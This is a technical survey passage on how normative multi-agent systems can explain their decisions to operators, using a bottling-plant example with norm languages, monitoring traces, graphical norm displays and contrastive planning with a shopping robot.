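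- If e′ ∈ ρ(e), d′ ∈ b(e′) and d ∈ b(e), then d′ ∈ ρ(d).

Under this condition, even a simple explanation for users must have a basis in the program. A domain-level explanation could give residue as a reason for the stop only if a recorded event about residue had contributed to it.

The prototype produces the levels for developers and designers, but not the one an operator needs, which requires a domain expert to specify which events matter and which of them explain others. The team has not yet tested the tool with users. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, a 2026 design for explainable robots, has a similar gap. It leaves the question of which explanations suit which people to future work, starting with the nuclear industry.

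A design-level explanation can also leave out the rule behind a decision. When someone asks the beer robot's prototype why it sent its refusal, the design-level answer refers to a numbered intention and a plan called "p__3". The Department of Health's limit appears only in the wording of the refusal. To get a normative explanation, a designer would have to record the rule as one of the reasons.

### The right level of detail

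After choosing the causes and the wording, the designer still has to decide how much detail to include. The operator could receive a single line about five misfills, or all five volumes with the times, the result of the cleaning and the sensor's service record. A more specific question can reduce the detail needed. In Winikoff's version of the coffee example, an agent asked why it fetched its own staff card gives six reasons, including that Ann was out. When asked why it used its own card instead of a colleague's, it gives only two reasons, that it had a card and that it preferred to use its own.

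Winikoff tested whether people benefit from the shorter answers. The analysis covered 104 participants, who read about the pancake robot and a search-and-rescue drone and received full explanations, contrastive ones or none. Participants trusted the systems more with contrastive explanations than with full ones, giving median ratings of 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone on a five-point scale. But when they compared the two kinds directly, they preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios, the full one in two others, and neither significantly in the remaining two. The shorter explanations also did not do significantly better when participants judged whether the level of detail was about right.

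In two scenarios, people who read a full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read none. Winikoff suspects that the explanations were too long or complex. This loss of confidence was a bad outcome because both systems were trustworthy, but it could be useful at the filling station, where an operator who sees all five readings may notice something odd about the sensor.

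Explanations can also be too short. In the bus ticket study, the most popular explanation was longer than two of the alternatives, and Winikoff and Sidorenko advise against explanations that consist of a single belief or goal. Koeman and colleagues' tool stops at a default point, such as the reason for choosing a plan, and lets the user click on parts of the answer to see the reasons behind them.

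Putting details behind a click works only if the first screen gives the operator a reason to click. Suppose all five misfills came after a change of liquid. If the first screen shows only the number of misfills, an operator who already suspects the valve has no reason to look further and may miss the detail that points to a wrong flow estimate.

### Arriving in time for the decision

An operator needs different information as events unfold. The human factors researcher Mica Endsley divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and foreseeing what comes next. An operator might perceive that a station is idle, understand that the plant agent has withdrawn it, and foresee that the order will finish late.

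In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory developed a model of agent transparency based on these levels. In their model, an agent first shows its current state, goals and intended actions. It then shows the reasoning behind them, including the constraints it took into account. Finally, it shows what it expects to happen and how uncertain it is. Experiments are needed to establish whether showing operators this information improves their performance.

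A norm contributes something at each level:

- Perception: it identifies the kind of event. A station that is waiting for an order looks the same as one under a sanction.
- Understanding: it supplies the standard. A reading of 183 ml means little to someone who doesn't know that the minimum is 190 ml and that a fifth misfill in a row ends the station's work.
- Foresight: it indicates what the agents will do next. The same rules apply to the other station, so three misfills in a row would send it for cleaning, and five would leave the plant with no station running.

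The operator can use the rules to predict how agents will react to a bad bottle, but needs an estimate of how the valve will behave to predict whether there will be one. If an agent can break a norm, the operator can infer from the norm only what the agent ought to do.

An explanation is timely if it arrives before the decision it is meant to inform, when the operator can attend to it. For the stopped station, this means before the repair begins. A message after the third misfill would be even more useful. The plant could report that it was cleaning the valve and that two more misfills would stop the station, and the operator could then check the level sensor while the station was still running.

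But an operator may miss an early message while clearing a jam at the other end of the line, and if most cleanings succeed, operators will learn to ignore such warnings. Yan, Burattini and colleagues' prototype, by contrast, reads the logs only after a run has finished. That suits a developer looking for a bug, but it would be too late for an operator deciding whether to approve a repair.

### Showing what the operator can do

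An explanation can be correct, clear and prompt and still not give the operator any action to take. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo, 2026), a survey of research on factories that adapt to their workers, describes such a case. Mohapatra and colleagues used wearable sensors to predict physical fatigue in 43 manufacturing workers. They applied SHAP, a method that scores how much each input contributes to a model's prediction, and the highest scores went to maximum heart rate and how fast the worker's chest rotated. A dashboard showed physiological signs and a continuous fatigue score in near real time.

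The scores may describe the model accurately, but a shift manager cannot directly change a worker's heart rate. Mohapatra and colleagues intended their estimates for adjusting work schedules, but the dashboard could not turn them into instructions for a particular workstation. Pereira and colleagues would prefer the system to tell people to lower the bench so that the worker doesn't have to reach overhead.

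That instruction requires information that the scores do not contain. Heart rate may predict fatigue even when no one knows what raised it. The cause could be the height of the bench, the heat or a short night's sleep. A system that gave advice about the bench based on the scores alone could not support that advice. Pereira and colleagues accept that such instructions need testing with operators, safety managers and occupational health practitioners.

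Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, call an explanation actionable if it supports practical action. They interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about imagined decisions with an AI system, such as choosing a drug dose or placing students in computer science courses. They compiled 60 actions from the interviews and linked them to 12 kinds of information. Some actions took place within the system, such as opening a patient's record, and others outside it, such as phoning a pharmacist. They also counted changes of mind as actions. One doctor, asked what the information would lead to, could think only of trusting the application more.

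The interviewees only said they would take these actions, and none of them worked in a plant. Still, the catalogue suggests that it would help the designer of the bottling line to write down what each piece of information should enable the operator to do. The count of five misfills supports only one action, approving the repair. If the plant also suggests measuring the last bottle by hand, the operator can test the explanation. If the bottle holds 183 ml, the sensor read it correctly, and the valve and the flow estimate remain possible causes. If it holds 200 ml, the sensor is wrong, and the operator saves an hour's work on the valve.

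A message can also be too actionable. An operator who follows the instruction "Repair the valve" will fix the wrong part if the sensor is at fault. An instruction is safer when it comes with the reason for it and a way to check that reason.

### When the properties conflict

The most serious conflict is between answering briefly and helping the operator find a fault. Miller describes how people play down a cause when the foil shares it. Suppose the operator asks why the plant agent stopped the station instead of cleaning it again. Both actions depend on readings from the same level sensor, so a brief contrastive answer would cite only the limits of three and five. That would answer the question but omit the sensor, the one component the operator should check before touching the valve.

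Winikoff's method relies on a related assumption, that a user who asks about one action accepted everything the agent did before it. Explanations therefore leave out the conditions for those earlier steps. This is often reasonable in conversation, but an operator who has just returned from elsewhere on the line has not accepted those earlier steps, and may be asking about the stop only because they noticed it first. When a decision depends on a sensor, the explanation should therefore name the sensor even when the operator does not ask about it.

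A complete explanation also takes time to read. The operator could work through five readings, the cleaning record and the sensor's service history, and would probably make a better decision, but the line keeps running in the meantime. How much of this to show first depends on how much harm a delay would do and whether the operator can undo the decision. The plant agent has already sent the remaining orders to the other station, so spending a few minutes checking a bottle would do little harm compared with dismantling a sound valve. If the station were pouring liquid onto the conveyor, the operator would need to know how to shut it off before learning the reasons.

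## Written norms and how an explanation is traced from them

A program can name the rule behind a decision only if it has the rule in a form it can process and records when the rule took effect. A person can understand "bottles must be within tolerance" as written, but the program's version must specify which station the rule binds, when the duty begins, which reading counts as a failure and what happens after one. If the program records these things as it runs, it can later use this record, called a trace, to work backwards from a decision to the facts and rules that led to it.

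Researchers designed most languages for writing norms to help agents follow and enforce the norms, not to help anyone explain them. Yan and colleagues list explainability as future work for the language they used to write the myJoghurt agents' norms. But enforcing a norm requires much of the same information as explaining a decision.

### How a program stores a norm

The language is called NPL(s). Yan and colleagues made it by adding sanctions to an older one, the Normative Programming Language (NPL), which Hübner, Boissier and Bordini (2010), in *From Organisation Specification to Normative Programming in Multi-Agent Organisations*, use as a simple target for translating more complex rules. A norm that creates an obligation has this form:

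```
norm name: activation condition
  -> obligation(agent, maintenance condition, goal, deadline)
```

When the activation condition becomes true, the interpreter (the program that applies the norms) creates an obligation for the agent. The goal is the state that the agent must bring about, and the maintenance condition must stay true for the obligation to continue. The deadline can be a time or an event, such as a room becoming full, an example from moise-lang, the developers' online repository for NPL.

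An obligation is always in one of four states:

- Active: the obligation is in force and its outcome is still open.
- Fulfilled: the agent reached the goal before the deadline.
- Unfulfilled: the deadline came first.
- Inactive: the maintenance condition stopped being true before either happened.

If a customer cancels an order while a bottle is half full, the obligation to fill that bottle can become inactive. The volume is out of range, but the station has not violated anything. An explanation that gave only the volume would be misleading.

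A norm can list sanction rules for each of the three final states, so it can reward an agent for fulfilling an obligation as well as punish it for failing. Each sanction rule has its own condition. In Yan and colleagues' example, Alice has three seconds to bring about a certain state. If she fails, a sanction rule fines her 20, unless she is in an emergency. The fine activates a second norm, which gives Bob two seconds to collect 200, the fine multiplied by a surcharge of ten. If he doesn't collect it in time, another rule removes him from the system.

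A full explanation of Alice's fine would have to mention the emergency exception, even though there was no emergency. The program cannot check whether she was in one, so it treats the absence of a report among its facts as proof that there was none. The example also needs Bob because the interpreter only records that a sanction is due, and some agent or machine then has to carry it out. A trace that ends with the interpreter's output would show that the plant agent should withdraw a station, but not whether it did.

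### Tracing why the station stopped

Here is a simplified version of the plant's filling norm, with the two sanctions that took the station out of service:

```
norm n1: request(Bottle, Liquid, Min, Max) & assigned(Bottle, Station)
  -> obligation(Station, n1, filled(Bottle, Liquid, Min, Max),
                volume(Bottle, V) & (V < Min | V > Max))
  if unfulfilled: withdraw(Station), repair(Station).
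```

sanction-rule withdraw(Station): misfills_in_a_row(Station, C) & C >= 5
  -> sanction(Station, no_more_orders).

sanction-rule repair(Station): misfills_in_a_row(Station, C) & C >= 5
  -> sanction(Station, manual_repair).
```

Capitalised words are blanks that the program fills in, "&" means "and", and "|" means "or". The norm takes effect when the plant agent assigns a requested bottle to a station, which must then fill it with the right liquid to a volume between the minimum and the maximum. As in Yan and colleagues' own code, the deadline is a bad result rather than a time, and it passes once the sensor reports a volume outside the range.

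The program reaches its decision in five steps:

| Step | Facts | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The fifth bottle goes to this station, with a range of 190–210 ml | Activation condition of n1 | The obligation to fill it becomes active |
| 2 | The sensor reports 183 ml | Deadline of n1: 183 is less than 190 | The obligation becomes unfulfilled |
| 3 | The station has five misfills in a row | "Withdraw": the count is at least five | A sanction of no more orders is due |
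| 4 | The station has five misfills in a row | "Repair": the count is at least five | A sanction of manual repair is due |
| 5 | Both sanctions are due | The plant agent's plans for carrying out sanctions | The plant agent takes the station off its list, sends the remaining orders to the other station and asks the operator for a repair |

A program can answer the operator by following these steps from the bottom up. The station stopped because it was due to get no more orders, and that was because it had misfilled five bottles in a row, which is the limit. The last bottle held 183 ml, below the minimum of 190 ml.

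The operator can go further back by asking about the earlier misfills. Each bottle had its own obligation, so each misfill adds at least three entries to the trace: the assignment, the reading and the failure. Five bottles add at least fifteen entries, not counting the cleaning. But the trace cannot go back beyond the sensor's readings or the number five in the sanction rules, because the program has no record of where either came from.

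If the plant uses the term "misfill", the trace needs another step showing that a reading of 183 ml counts as a misfill. In *Regulation Management in Multi-Agent Systems*, Yan, Nardin and colleagues store definitions like this, called constitutive norms, separately from the regulative ones. Engineers may change a definition while the line is running, so the trace should also record which version applied to each bottle.

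### What the code leaves out or obscures

In the code above, the norm's name, n1, appears where the maintenance condition belongs. This convention comes from the original NPL, in which Hübner and colleagues put the reason for the obligation in that position. The reason had to include the norm's name, so any program that found the obligation could look up the norm behind it. The obligation lasted only as long as the norm's activation condition remained true.

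In NPL(s), designers can put any condition in the part of an obligation that can hold the norm's name. Yan and colleagues kept the name in the plant's code but wrote "true" in the example of Alice, so her obligation does not identify its norm. The record of a sanction is similarly incomplete, since it includes the agent and the penalty but not the sanction rule or the count that satisfied it. To explain a sanction later, a program therefore has to log which rule the interpreter applies, and to which facts, when it applies the rule.

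Yan and colleagues' code for the unit agents is also less direct than the simplified version. Their filling norm has no sanctions. Each new level reading activates a second norm that obliges the unit agent to update its records of the valve agent's performance. This obligation becomes unfulfilled if the bottle was misfilled and the valve agent's image, the running assessment of its work, has dropped below a threshold. One of two sanction rules then applies. If the number of consecutive misfills is below a limit, the valve agent has to adjust its estimate of the flow rate. Otherwise, the valve has to clean itself.

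A literal trace of a cleaning would therefore show that the unit agent did not fulfil its obligation to update its records, and that the valve had to clean itself as a result. This would accurately describe what the program computed, but an operator reading it would look for a fault in the record-keeping, so someone has to translate the programming device back into the rule it implements.

The literal trace includes a condition for cleaning that a neater explanation might miss. Yan and colleagues' summary of the sanctions gives only three violations in a row as the condition, but in the code the image must also be below its threshold. If a valve agent with a good record misfilled three bottles in a row, an operator who knew only the summary would expect a cleaning and might mistake the lack of one for a fault.

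### The five-part norm of the CONTRACT project

The European research project CONTRACT developed software for contracts that programs can read and monitor. Its norms have five parts, but not the same five that Winikoff and colleagues use. They leave out the consequence of a violation and add a condition that ends the norm. Meneguzzi, Modgil and colleagues (2009), in *Monitoring and Explanation of Contract Execution*, apply this format to the repair of aircraft engines. The filling norm fits it too:

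| Part | Repairing an engine | Filling a bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Obligation | Obligation |
| Activation | The engine's manufacturer sends a repair request | The plant agent assigns the bottle to the station |
| Condition | The engine works again, or no more than seven days have passed | The bottle holds 190–210 ml, or the station has not finished filling it |
| Expiration | The engine works again, or more than seven days have passed | The bottle leaves the station |
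| Target | The service site that repairs engines | The filling station |

The condition must be true the whole time the norm is in force, unlike the goal in NPL(s), which the agent only has to reach once. This is why each condition in the table has a second half. Without it, the service site would be in violation as soon as the request arrived, and the station as soon as it received an empty bottle.

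With this kind of condition, an agent can violate a norm, comply, and then violate it again. Meneguzzi and colleagues' example is a driver who must keep to the left but might drift across the road and back. In a bottling plant, the format would suit a rule that a heated liquid must stay below a set temperature, because the liquid can overheat and then cool down.

The expiration condition determines whether a duty still applies after it is violated. The service site's obligation expires on the eighth day, whether or not the engine works. In Croitoru and colleagues' similar example about a car, a repair shop also has seven days, but its obligation expires only when it has repaired the car, so a late shop still has to do the work. An explanation that described a norm only as "expired" would be ambiguous, because in the engine example that could mean either a finished repair or a missed deadline.

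Sanctions are further norms. If the shop has not repaired the car after seven days, a second norm obliges it to do the repair for free. This is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which takes effect because an agent has violated another obligation. The free repair is traced to the second norm, whose activation condition refers to the violation of the first.

### Monitoring engine repairs

Meneguzzi and colleagues built a monitor that tracks such norms and explains violations. In their scenario, an airline pays an engine manufacturer to keep its engines available. The manufacturer subcontracts repairs to a service site, which orders parts from suppliers. A late supplier may delay the service site, and the manufacturer may then break its contract with the airline. Anyone investigating that breach needs to trace it back to the supplier's delay.

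The monitor represents each norm as a network of five nodes:

- S0: the norm is a general template that nothing has activated yet.
- S1: the activation condition has come true, and the monitor has made a copy of the norm for the particular engine and service site.
- S2: the condition holds. The agent is complying with the obligation or, if the norm is a permission, making use of it.
- S3: the condition does not hold. The agent is violating the obligation or not using the permission.
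- S4: the norm has expired.

A new copy moves from S1 straight to S2 or S3. It can switch between S2 and S3 until it reaches S4, where the monitor stops tracking it. Each move requires an observation that matches the label on the connection between two nodes. The monitor also needs regular messages about the time, because no event on the eighth day indicates that an engine is still broken.

Observations come from parties that everyone in the contract trusts. For example, a bank can confirm that a service site has paid for parts, which is useful because the supplier or the service site might have an interest in lying about the payment.

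The simplest explanation of a violation names the norm. A more useful one adds the observation that moved the norm to S3, such as the eighth day arriving with no repair reported. Meneguzzi and colleagues call this a single-ATN explanation, after the augmented transition networks they use. It gives the immediate cause of the violation but not what led up to it.

To find the earlier events, the monitor looks for observations that activated, violated or ended more than one norm. It can detect these because it sends every observation to every network. It then joins the single-norm explanations wherever they share an observation. For example, a repair request activates both the obligation to repair the engine and the permission to order parts from a certain supplier, so the explanation of a late repair can include what happened to the order.

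This still misses anything the contract does not regulate. For example, if the contract between the manufacturer and the service site has no rule about how suppliers answer enquiries, the monitor receives no observations of those answers. Meneguzzi and colleagues solve this by adding norms whose only purpose is to produce better explanations. These norms are all permissions, such as a permission for the supplier to state when a part will be available. They do not change anyone's duties, but they make the monitor record the events they mention.

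### Two late engines

In the first of two simulated scenarios, a service site has seven days to repair an engine. It may order parts from supplier 1 or supplier 2, but not from supplier 3. Supplier 1 has the part in stock and promises to deliver it in time, so the service site orders it. Nobody has reported a repair by the eighth day, so the monitor records a violation.

When only the contract's norms are monitored, the explanation consists of three observations: the service site received a repair request, it ordered a part from supplier 1, and it did not repair the engine in time. All three are true, but they don't show whether the part was late, the work was slow, or the service site chose a supplier it should have known was unreliable.

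Meneguzzi and colleagues then add four permissions. The service site may ask supplier 1 whether the part is available, supplier 1 may answer, the service site may reject the offer, and supplier 1 may deliver within the time it promised. When the simulation runs again, these permissions connect the repair request to the enquiry, the promise, the order and the delivery. If the permission to deliver on time goes unused after the order, the supplier was late. The user can also see that the promised date was acceptable when the service site placed the order. The user can add norms about shipping and run the simulation again to find out whether the supplier or its carrier caused the delay.

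In the second scenario, supplier 1 cannot deliver in time and supplier 2 does not have the part. Supplier 3 is available, but the service site may not order from it, so the repair is late again. The missed deadline is the only thing any agent did wrong. A designer who sees this explanation may decide to relax the contract's prohibition when no other supplier can help. With that change, the service site buys from supplier 3 and returns the engine on time.

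The two scenarios show what designers can learn when they can repeat events. The extra permissions come too late for the run that prompted them, because the monitor did not record the relevant observations. The operator at the bottling plant can't replay the morning with more monitoring, so the engineers would have to decide in advance which events an operator might ask about, such as a change of liquid or a service visit to the level sensor.

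A shared observation is also weak evidence of a cause. Meneguzzi and colleagues write that when one observation affects several norms, the violations or fulfilments of those norms have a common cause. But the repair request activated every norm in the contract, including the permission to use supplier 2, which played no part in the first scenario's delay. The request didn't make the repair late either. It only connects the norms, and the user still has to work out which of them mattered. In the second scenario, the best evidence that the prohibition mattered comes from running the simulation without it.

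Both scenarios ran on a computer, in a simplified version of the industry that left out the airlines and treated every repair as a replacement of parts. Meneguzzi and colleagues also assume that the monitor can observe everything relevant and that its observers are accurate. The operator cannot assume this, and if the level sensor misread a full bottle, the monitor would produce the same explanation as for a real misfill.

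### Drawing the status of a norm

The traces so far consist of formulas and lists, which an operator without training in logic may find hard to read. Croitoru, Oren and colleagues (2010) propose drawing them instead in *Graphically Explaining Norms*. The drawings are meant for designers, who need to find redundant or badly specified norms, and for people such as a mediator in a contract dispute, who has to know which party violated which norm before deciding on a penalty.

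Norms can be written as conceptual graphs, diagrams in which boxes represent things and ovals represent the relations between them. For example, a diagram could connect boxes for Bob's repair shop, a car and the time 12 to an oval labelled "arrives". To check whether a norm's condition is true, the program tries to match the diagram of the condition to the diagram of the known facts. A specific item can match a more general one, so "this car arrives at Bob's shop" satisfies the condition "a vehicle arrives at a repair shop".

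The matching has an exact logical meaning. Let Φ(G) be the translation of a diagram G into first-order logic, and Φ(V) the translation of the vocabulary V, which includes statements such as "every car is a vehicle". Then G matches H exactly when G follows logically from H and the vocabulary:

- Φ(V), Φ(H) ⊨ Φ(G)

Lines drawn between the matching parts therefore show why the conclusion follows. The user doesn't need a separate explanation of the logic.

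Each norm is represented as a tree with four levels. The top level is the norm as a whole, followed by its activation condition, the condition that must hold while it is in force, and its expiration condition. If a condition can come true in several ways, the tree has a branch for each. *Graphical norms via conceptual graphs* (Croitoru, Oren and colleagues, 2012), the fullest account of the method, uses colours to show the norm's status. A norm's nodes are white until it is activated. Once it is active, each node is grey if the facts satisfy it and black if they do not.

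Suppose a car arrives at Bob's shop on day 12, so Bob has until day 19 to repair it. On day 15, the node for "the car works again" is black, but the node for "it is not yet day 19" is grey. One grey node at this level is enough for compliance. If the car is still broken on day 19, both nodes are black and Bob is in violation. For the fifth bottle at the filling station, the two nodes would be "the station has not finished filling it" and "it holds 190–210 ml". If the station finished filling it at 183 ml, both would be black.

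The drawings also include permissions that make exceptions to obligations. If the power fails on day 14, Bob has permission to finish as late as day 28, so he has not violated his obligation even though the car is late on day 20. The node for the repair then appears in grey with a black centre, and dashed lines connect it to the permission. An operator could use a display like this to see why liquid on the conveyor is not a violation while a station is flushing its valve.

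Croitoru and colleagues' other example reveals a possible flaw in how they handle exceptions. A rescue unit must travel to a casualty and then either collect the person or give them medicine. A permission exempts it from treating dead casualties. The unit has room on board and learns of a dead casualty but doesn't travel there. According to Croitoru and colleagues, it has violated nothing, because the permission makes an exception to one of the two ways of complying. Yet the unit could still have collected the body, and whoever wrote the obligation may have wanted it to. The drawing makes this easier to notice because it shows that the permission applies to only one branch.

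Croitoru and colleagues' program also treats anything it has no record of as false. If nobody has reported that Bob repaired the car, the program adds the statement that he did not, so a lost message would look the same as a repair that was never made. The 2012 method shows a norm's status at only one moment, but the plant agent stopped the station because five bottles in a row were misfilled. A drawing of the fifth bottle's norm would explain that misfill but not why the agent stopped the station.

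It is unclear how much the drawings help. Croitoru and colleagues had only anecdotal evidence from early trials, and they left a comparison with text for later. They cite research in which non-experts found graphical representations easier to understand than logic, but an operator would more likely be choosing between a drawing and a plain sentence.

### Large sets of rules

A real plant would have many more norms than these examples, which would make the traces larger. Every rule that can contribute to a decision adds steps, and in Meneguzzi and colleagues' monitor, every norm that shares an observation can add a branch. Croitoru and colleagues warn that even technical experts find it extremely difficult to work out the effects of a large set of written norms.

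Designers can write rules in a richer language and have a program translate them into simple ones. Hübner and colleagues do this for a team writing a paper. The designer specifies roles, such as editor and writer, along with shared goals and who is responsible for them. A program then converts this specification into NPL. Hübner and colleagues acknowledge that the result is longer and harder for humans to read, although computers process it efficiently.

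The translation makes it harder to cite the right rule. In the translated program, one general norm creates the obligations for all the team's goals. It applies to a goal when an agent has committed to a set of tasks, the team has the right number of members for each set, and the members have completed any earlier goals that the goal depends on. Tracing why a writer must finish a section by Friday would lead to this general norm, which the designer never wrote. A useful explanation would have to cite the designer's own rule about writers, so the translator should record which original rule each part of the program came from.

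Hübner and colleagues also assume that the norms are consistent and leave it to the programmer or the translator to ensure this, which becomes harder as the number of norms grows. Other methods, such as deontic answer set programming, can produce traces even when norms conflict.

### Decisions that no rule mentions

The operator may ask about an action that no norm covers. For example, after stopping the station, the plant agent sent all the remaining orders to the other one. The operator might ask whether this was allowed, since one station now has to do the work of two. In the original NPL, an agent may do whatever no norm prevents. NPL(s) also supports written permissions, but if nobody has written one for the action, the only answer is that no rule forbids it.

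This answer is hard for the operator to check because someone has to search every rule to confirm that none limits a station's workload, whereas reading one rule is enough to confirm that a station is limited to five misfills. The answer also doesn't show whether the engineers considered and accepted the extra load or never thought about it. The operator has some reason to let the plant agent carry on if the engineers accepted the load, but otherwise may be the first person to judge whether it is safe.

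Engineers could write down the permissions they consider important, either as exceptions or only to improve explanations, but they would then have to label the two kinds differently. A permission that Meneguzzi and colleagues add for monitoring only describes something an agent could do. If the display presented it like a contract clause, a user could mistake it for a right the parties had agreed on.

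*JustAct* (Esterhuyse, Müller and van Binsbergen, 2025) is a framework for organisations that exchange sensitive data, such as hospitals sharing medical records. It treats an action as prohibited, rather than permitted, unless the agent can support it with statements that other agents have made, including at least one that the participants currently agree on. The statements must also be free of contradictions and other defects that the participants have defined in advance. Agents have to gather this support themselves before they act, and auditors can check it afterwards.

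In the language that Esterhuyse and colleagues use, every conclusion has a proof tree showing step by step how it follows from the rules, so a permitted action can always be traced to the rules that allow it. Requiring a written permission for each action suits medical records, where it is usually better to wait than to share data without permission. On a bottling line, the plant agent would have needed a written permission to send the remaining orders to the other station. If the engineers had forgotten to write one, both stations would have stood idle until somebody did.

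## Why this action and not another

An operator can see from a trace how the plant agent came to stop the filling station, but not why it didn't clean the valve again. To explain that, a program can take the operator's alternative (the foil), work out the best course of action that includes it, and compare the norms that course breaks with those the agent's own course breaks. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) calls the course that includes the foil a contrastive plan. The program has to compute this plan because the agent never carried it out, so it isn't in any log.

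### The shopping robot

In *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions*, Kasenberg and colleagues do this for a robot that shops for its owner. The store sells a pair of glasses and a watch. The owner wants both, but the robot has enough money for only one. It could also leave with items without paying.

The robot's rules are in temporal logic, a language for describing sequences of events. G means "always", F means "eventually", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The robot has two rules:

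- Theft rule: ⟨o⟩ G¬(leave ∧ holding(o) ∧ ¬bought(o)). The robot must never leave while holding an object that it has not bought.
- Shopping rule: ⟨o⟩ F(leave ∧ holding(o)). The robot must eventually leave with as many objects as possible.

The ⟨o⟩ at the front means that the program checks the rule separately for each object. A rule's violation cost is the number of objects for which it fails, so stealing both objects has twice the violation cost of stealing one.

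Each rule also has a weight and a priority. Within a priority level, the program multiplies each rule's violation cost by its weight and adds up the results, so the robot can trade one rule off against another. It cannot trade between levels. To avoid a single violation at a higher level, it will accept any number at a lower one. The theft rule has priority 1 and the shopping rule priority 0, which gives these costs:

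| Course of action | Theft rule (priority 1) | Shopping rule (priority 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the glasses and leave | 0 | 1 |
| Buy the watch and leave | 0 | 1 |
| Leave with nothing | 0 | 2 |
| Buy the watch and steal the glasses | 1 | 0 |
| Steal both | 2 | 0 |

Buying the glasses and buying the watch are equally good, and the robot happens to buy the glasses.

### Four answers to "why?"

Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz (2020), in *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions*, set out how the program finds an answer. A question has the form "why ψ?", where ψ is a statement in temporal logic about what the agent did. The foil is any course of action that makes ψ false. The program works as follows:

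1. It checks whether ψ is true of what the agent did. If not, the question has a false premise.
2. It looks for a course of action that makes ψ false, ignoring all the agent's rules. If there is none, the agent had no alternative.
3. It adds "ψ is false" to the agent's rules, at a higher priority than any of them, and plans again. The result is the course that includes the foil and otherwise breaks the rules as little as possible.
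4. It compares the violation costs of this course with those of the real one.

The shopping robot can give four kinds of answer:

| Finding | What the user asks about | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| False premise | Why the robot bought nothing | It did buy the glasses |
| No alternative | Why it did not buy everything | Buying everything was impossible |
| Equally good alternative | Why it bought the glasses | It could have avoided this without breaking a more important rule |
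| Worse alternative | Why it did not leave with everything | It could have, but only by breaking a more important rule |

When the user asks why the robot did not leave with everything, the program plans again and finds that the robot could have bought the watch and stolen only the glasses. This is a fairer comparison with the robot's purchase than stealing both objects, which would make the alternative look worse than it has to be. The user can then ask how the robot would have carried out this plan, which rules it would have broken and why that would have been worse. The program answers the last question by saying that stealing the glasses is worse than going home without the watch.

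For each broken rule, the program also stores the smallest set of facts that proves the violation. For the theft, these facts are that, at the last step, the robot has left the store, is holding the glasses and has not bought them. The robot's replies do not yet include these facts, but an operator could use them to check a claim about a broken rule.

The answer that something was impossible is less helpful. The robot could not buy everything because it was short of money, but the program does not determine the cause, as Kasenberg and colleagues acknowledge. An operator told only that a second cleaning was impossible would not know whether to refill the cleaning fluid or call an engineer.

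### Stopping the station or cleaning the valve

The plant agent follows fixed triggers and does not plan. To use this method, engineers would have to give it a planner and restate the triggers as rules with priorities and weights. Suppose they choose these:

| Rule | Priority | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal: never send a bottle to a station with five misfills in a row | 1 | 1 |
| Tolerance: never misfill a bottle | 1 | 2 |
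| Deadline: fill every bottle by the deadline | 0 | 1 |

The order has 20 bottles left, and the other station can fill only 14 of them by the deadline. The first cleaning made no difference, so the agent's model of the plant predicts that a second one won't either.

The operator asks why the agent stopped the station instead of cleaning the valve again. The foil has to include using the station afterwards, because otherwise the planner could clean the valve and then stop the station anyway. The planner looks for the cheapest way to do both, which is to clean the valve and send the station a single bottle. That bottle would be misfilled but on time:

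| Course of action | Cost at priority 1 | Cost at priority 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the station | 0 | 6 late bottles = 6 |
| Clean the valve and send one more bottle | 1 × 1 (withdrawal) + 1 × 2 (tolerance) = 3 | 5 late bottles = 5 |

The operator would learn that the agent could have cleaned the valve and kept using the station, but only by breaking the withdrawal and tolerance rules, which both outrank the deadline.

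Now suppose the model predicts that a second cleaning would work. The next bottle would still break the withdrawal rule, but it would be filled correctly and end the run of misfills. The station could then fill the other five bottles without breaking any rule. Cleaning would cause one breach at priority 1 and none at priority 0. Yet the agent would still stop the station, making six bottles late to avoid that one breach. The explanation would show the operator that the rule is badly designed, and the operator could ask the engineers to allow one more bottle after a cleaning.

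The decision also depends on the weights. If the engineers moved the deadline up to priority 1 and gave it a weight of 4, stopping the station would carry a penalty of 6 × 4 = 24. Sending it all six bottles would carry a penalty of 6 × (1 + 2) = 18 even if it misfilled every one, so the agent would keep it running. An operator who thinks the decision was wrong may be disagreeing with a weight that an engineer chose months earlier.

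Counting violations also ignores how serious each one is. A bottle at 183 ml and one at 189 ml each count as one misfill, although the second is almost acceptable. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (2022), which ranks values written in temporal logic, has a similar limitation with values that an agent can partly satisfy.

### Turning a formula into English

Few operators can read temporal logic. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) investigated how researchers, as well as learners, misunderstand its formulas, using three written surveys and one study in which participants talked through their reasoning. The shopping robot therefore translates its rules into English. This is how it converts the theft rule, where ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is":

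| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Start with the rule | ⟨o⟩ G¬(leave ∧ holding(o) ∧ ¬bought(o)) |
| Treat ⟨o⟩ as "for every object" | ∀o G¬(leave ∧ holding(o) ∧ ¬bought(o)) |
| Move the "not" to the front | ¬∃o F(leave ∧ holding(o) ∧ ¬bought(o)) |
| Turn the part in brackets into a clause | ¬∃o "I eventually leave the store while holding o, which I have not bought" |
| Put words in place of the variable | ¬ "I eventually leave the store while holding any thing which I have not bought" |
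| Apply the "not", leave out "eventually" and add "must" | "I must not leave the store while holding anything which I have not bought" |

Moving the "not" changes the form of the rule but not its meaning, since "always not" is the same as "not eventually". The program builds the clause from phrases a designer has supplied, such as "I am holding o" for holding(o). To choose the main verb, it sorts the conditions, putting those without a "not" first and, among these, the agent's actions first, so the sentence is about leaving while holding something rather than holding something while leaving.

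The translator handles only rules that consist of a single "always" or "eventually" followed by a list of conditions. It could translate the withdrawal rule, but not a rule that every repair request must eventually get a reply, because that rule has an "eventually" inside an "always". Kasenberg and colleagues doubt that every formula in their language has a coherent English version.

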